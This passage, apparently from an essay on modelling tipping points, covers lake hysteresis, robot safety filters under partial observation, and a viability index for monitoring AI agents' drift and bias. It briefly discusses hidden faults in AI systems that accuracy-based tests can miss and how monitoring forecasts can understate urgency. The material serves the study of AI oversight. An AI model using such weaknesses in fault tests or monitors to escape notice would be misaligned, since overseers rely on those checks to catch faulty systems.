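where a is the inflow, the second term is loss, and the third is recycling from the mud at the bottom, with strength r. A model without sediment holds r constant. In a real lake, phosphorus builds up in the mud, which raises r. The next table gives the consequences of the equation for three values.

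| Strength of recycling, r | A clear lake turns turbid if inflow exceeds | A turbid lake clears if inflow falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
| 1.8 | 0.154 | 0.094 |
| 2.2 | 0.121 | No inflow is low enough |

Ecologists call the difference between the two thresholds hysteresis. In an example from Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, forest turns to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, but savanna turns back to forest only at about 2,000. They add that when several forces act together, it is better to think of a tipping line or surface than a tipping point. In the lake model, the critical inflow forms such a line because it depends on r.

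Once r passes 2, cutting the inflow can't clear a turbid lake. Suppose r is 1.8 and rises by 1 per cent a year while the lake stays turbid. In the model with constant r, people can clear the lake whenever they choose to cut the inflow, but with r rising they have less than 11 years to do it. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe the same effect, in which phosphorus in the sediment weakens the clear state and eventually makes the turbid one permanent.

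Leaving sediment out of a model can also make its forecast too pessimistic. If r is constant at 2.2, the lake never recovers. But if people stop the inflow and r then falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the lake clears after about 95 years. Real lakes may take much longer, as the title of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* suggests. In it, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter says this kind of damage is not reversible without substantial changes in soil management.

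Knowing what a lake's recovery would take is often more useful than knowing whether it can recover at all. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) applies viability theory to lakes and measures resilience by the cost of restoring them. *Lake eutrophication* extends the approach to three variables: phosphorus in the water, the yearly input from human activity, and phosphorus in the sediment.

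A modeller can detect a missing slow variable by checking whether the same remedy works less well after a longer delay. In an AI transition, the slow variable might be how far companies have rebuilt their equipment and procedures around AI. A country that switched its AI systems off after one year might be back to normal in a week, but after ten years it might have no manual equipment left. A modeller with data only from early shutdowns would conclude that dependence is easy to reverse.

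### A variable nobody observes

Sometimes the modeller knows which variable matters but nobody can observe it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a robot arm with a safety filter, a program that replaces a planned action with a safer one when it predicts failure. The filter learns from recorded data how the world responds to the robot and uses this to predict failures.

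In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one filter on ordinary camera images and another on camera and infrared images, using 180 recorded movements. Without a filter, the arm would have left the pan where it was. In 20 trials each, the filter trained with infrared always lifted the pan, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 85 per cent. The camera-only filter's learned representation left out temperature, so it was poor at identifying which action would help as well as when to act.

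In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera can detect a spill only once it has started. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, the model made that mistake only once.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide the problem. Using one camera image, a simple classifier correctly judged whether the wax was too hot in 87 per cent of cases. But most images showed safe wax, and the score fell to 63 per cent when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight. Guessing would score 50 per cent. They recommend measuring how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. By their estimate, the camera removed 22 per cent and the infrared sensor 80 per cent. Accuracy scores for tests of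 hidden faults in AI have the same weakness. If 5 per cent of systems have such a fault, a test that passes every system is 95 per cent accurate but detects none of the faults.

There are partial remedies for missing information. When Kim and colleagues used infrared images in training but only the camera in operation, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though generally earlier than it needed to. Caution can also make up for missing information, but it blocks some actions that would have been safe. For the rice, they made the filters intervene at a lower predicted risk, aiming to miss about 12 per cent of spills. The filter with touch and the camera-only filter then each let 14 per cent of full bottles spill. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it 60 per cent of the time and the camera-only filter 18 per cent.

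A model's date may be unreliable if two situations look identical but end differently, like the full and the empty bottle. A modeller who can't tell an AI system with a hidden fault from one without should compute the date for the worse case, and state what would be lost by acting that early if there is no fault. Bajcsy and Fisac propose similar filters for conversations between people and AI, where part of the relevant state is what a person believes and intends, which no sensor measures directly.

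### Drawing a line into the future

A regulator could skip the model and extend a trend. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose this for individual AI agents at work. Their system tracks three margins, for drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups of customers, and instability. Each is 1 when there is no problem and 0 at the limit. A viability index V averages them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The system fits a straight line with slope b to the last 50 values of the index, and if b is negative, it estimates the time left as

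t* = −V/b

This assumes local linearity, meaning that the index keeps falling at its recent pace. Suppose the index follows 1 − (t/100)², which falls slowly at first and then faster. After 50 operations the index is 0.75, and the fitted line predicts that it will reach zero in about 150 more operations, but it does so in 50. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that a straight line overestimates the time left in an accelerating collapse. They also fit a curve and issue a warning if it fits much better than the line. This check would catch the smooth decline in this example, but it could still fail if the data are noisy or the index jumps suddenly.

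Averaging the margins causes a second error, even when every trend is linear. In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent screens loan applications and gradually begins rejecting more people from a minority group. After 300 operations the margins are 0.960, 0.376 and 0.833, and the index is 0.760. Only the second margin is falling. The formula gives another 1,219 operations until the index reaches zero, but the second margin reaches zero after 181 more. The index is still about 0.65 at that point because the other two margins remain high.

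Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative because it is an upper bound on the time left, but someone deciding when to act needs a lower bound. The error does no harm in their example because a separate limit on unequal treatment makes the system intervene at operation 300. But a modeller who borrowed only the index and its formula would get a date almost seven times too far away. They suggest fitting a line to each margin as an improvement.

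Even a perfect forecast of when a system will leave the safe set doesn't give the point of no return. In the comparison of safe sets, a line through the figures for institutional capacity up to the last date for action would be flat, so it would give no deadline.

Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, false alarms or comparisons with simpler systems. Their worked examples apply the equations to assumed numbers, and they leave quantitative tests to later work. One such test would replay the records of failed agents, compute t* at each step, and compare it with the time actually left.

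### Was the threshold derived or put in by hand?

Some thresholds follow from a model's dynamics, while others are assumptions the modeller added. A reader can tell which kind a threshold is by deleting it from the model and starting one run just below its value and one just above, with people taking the best available actions. If the two runs end in different places, the dynamics produced the threshold.

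In the backlog example, the limit of 50 passes this test because, under full repair, a backlog of 49 eventually shrinks to zero while one of 51 grows without end. The limit of 100 fails because backlogs of 99 and 101 both keep growing. Sahoo's threshold for institutional capacity also fails, since capacity declines in the same way on both sides of it.

A threshold set by hand can be reasonable. A limit on global warming, for example, is partly a decision about how much damage people will accept. But the modeller then has to say who chose the threshold and why, and shouldn't present a path crossing it as a discovery.

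A derived threshold can still depend on the modeller's choice of equation. If new faults appeared at a constant 4 a month instead of in proportion to the backlog, staff could always catch up, and the limit of 50 would no longer apply. The last date for action would then be month 17.5, when the backlog reaches 100. So the modeller should also try another plausible form of the equation.

Proofs can also have their result built in. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their controller always has a permitted action and that its kernel is never empty. Both results hold because shutting the agent down is always permitted and counts as acceptable. They acknowledge that the agent's ability to stay safe while running is only a working assumption.

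### A report form

A one-page form shows readers these choices. The version below is filled in for the backlog example, where the last date for action is month 5.1. Each row changes one entry and leaves the others unchanged.

| Item | Entry | Change to test | New last date (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Backlog of faults | Add the two months it takes to hire repair staff | 3.1 |
| Actions and who holds them | The company can repair up to 5 faults a month | Up to 6 a month | 6.9 |
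| Default path | No repairs | The company already repairs 2 a month | 11.0 |
| Safe set | Backlog of at most 100 | At most 80 | 5.1 |
| Target set | None | Clear the backlog within 12 months of starting repairs | 1.5 |
| Horizon | Forever | Until month 24 | 6.7 |
| Thresholds and their sources | 100, put in by hand; 50, derived from growth of 10 per cent a month and the repair limit | Growth of 12 per cent | 2.7 |
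| The same | The same | Growth of 8 per cent | 9.2 |
| Numerical method | Exact solution | Grid spacing of 1 fault, time step of 1 month | 6.9 |

In this example, the company would learn more from measuring the growth rate than from debating whether 80 or 100 faults is acceptable. The form should also include the worst plausible combination of changes, because their effects can add up. If the backlog grows by 12 per cent a month and hiring takes two months, the company has about three weeks to decide.
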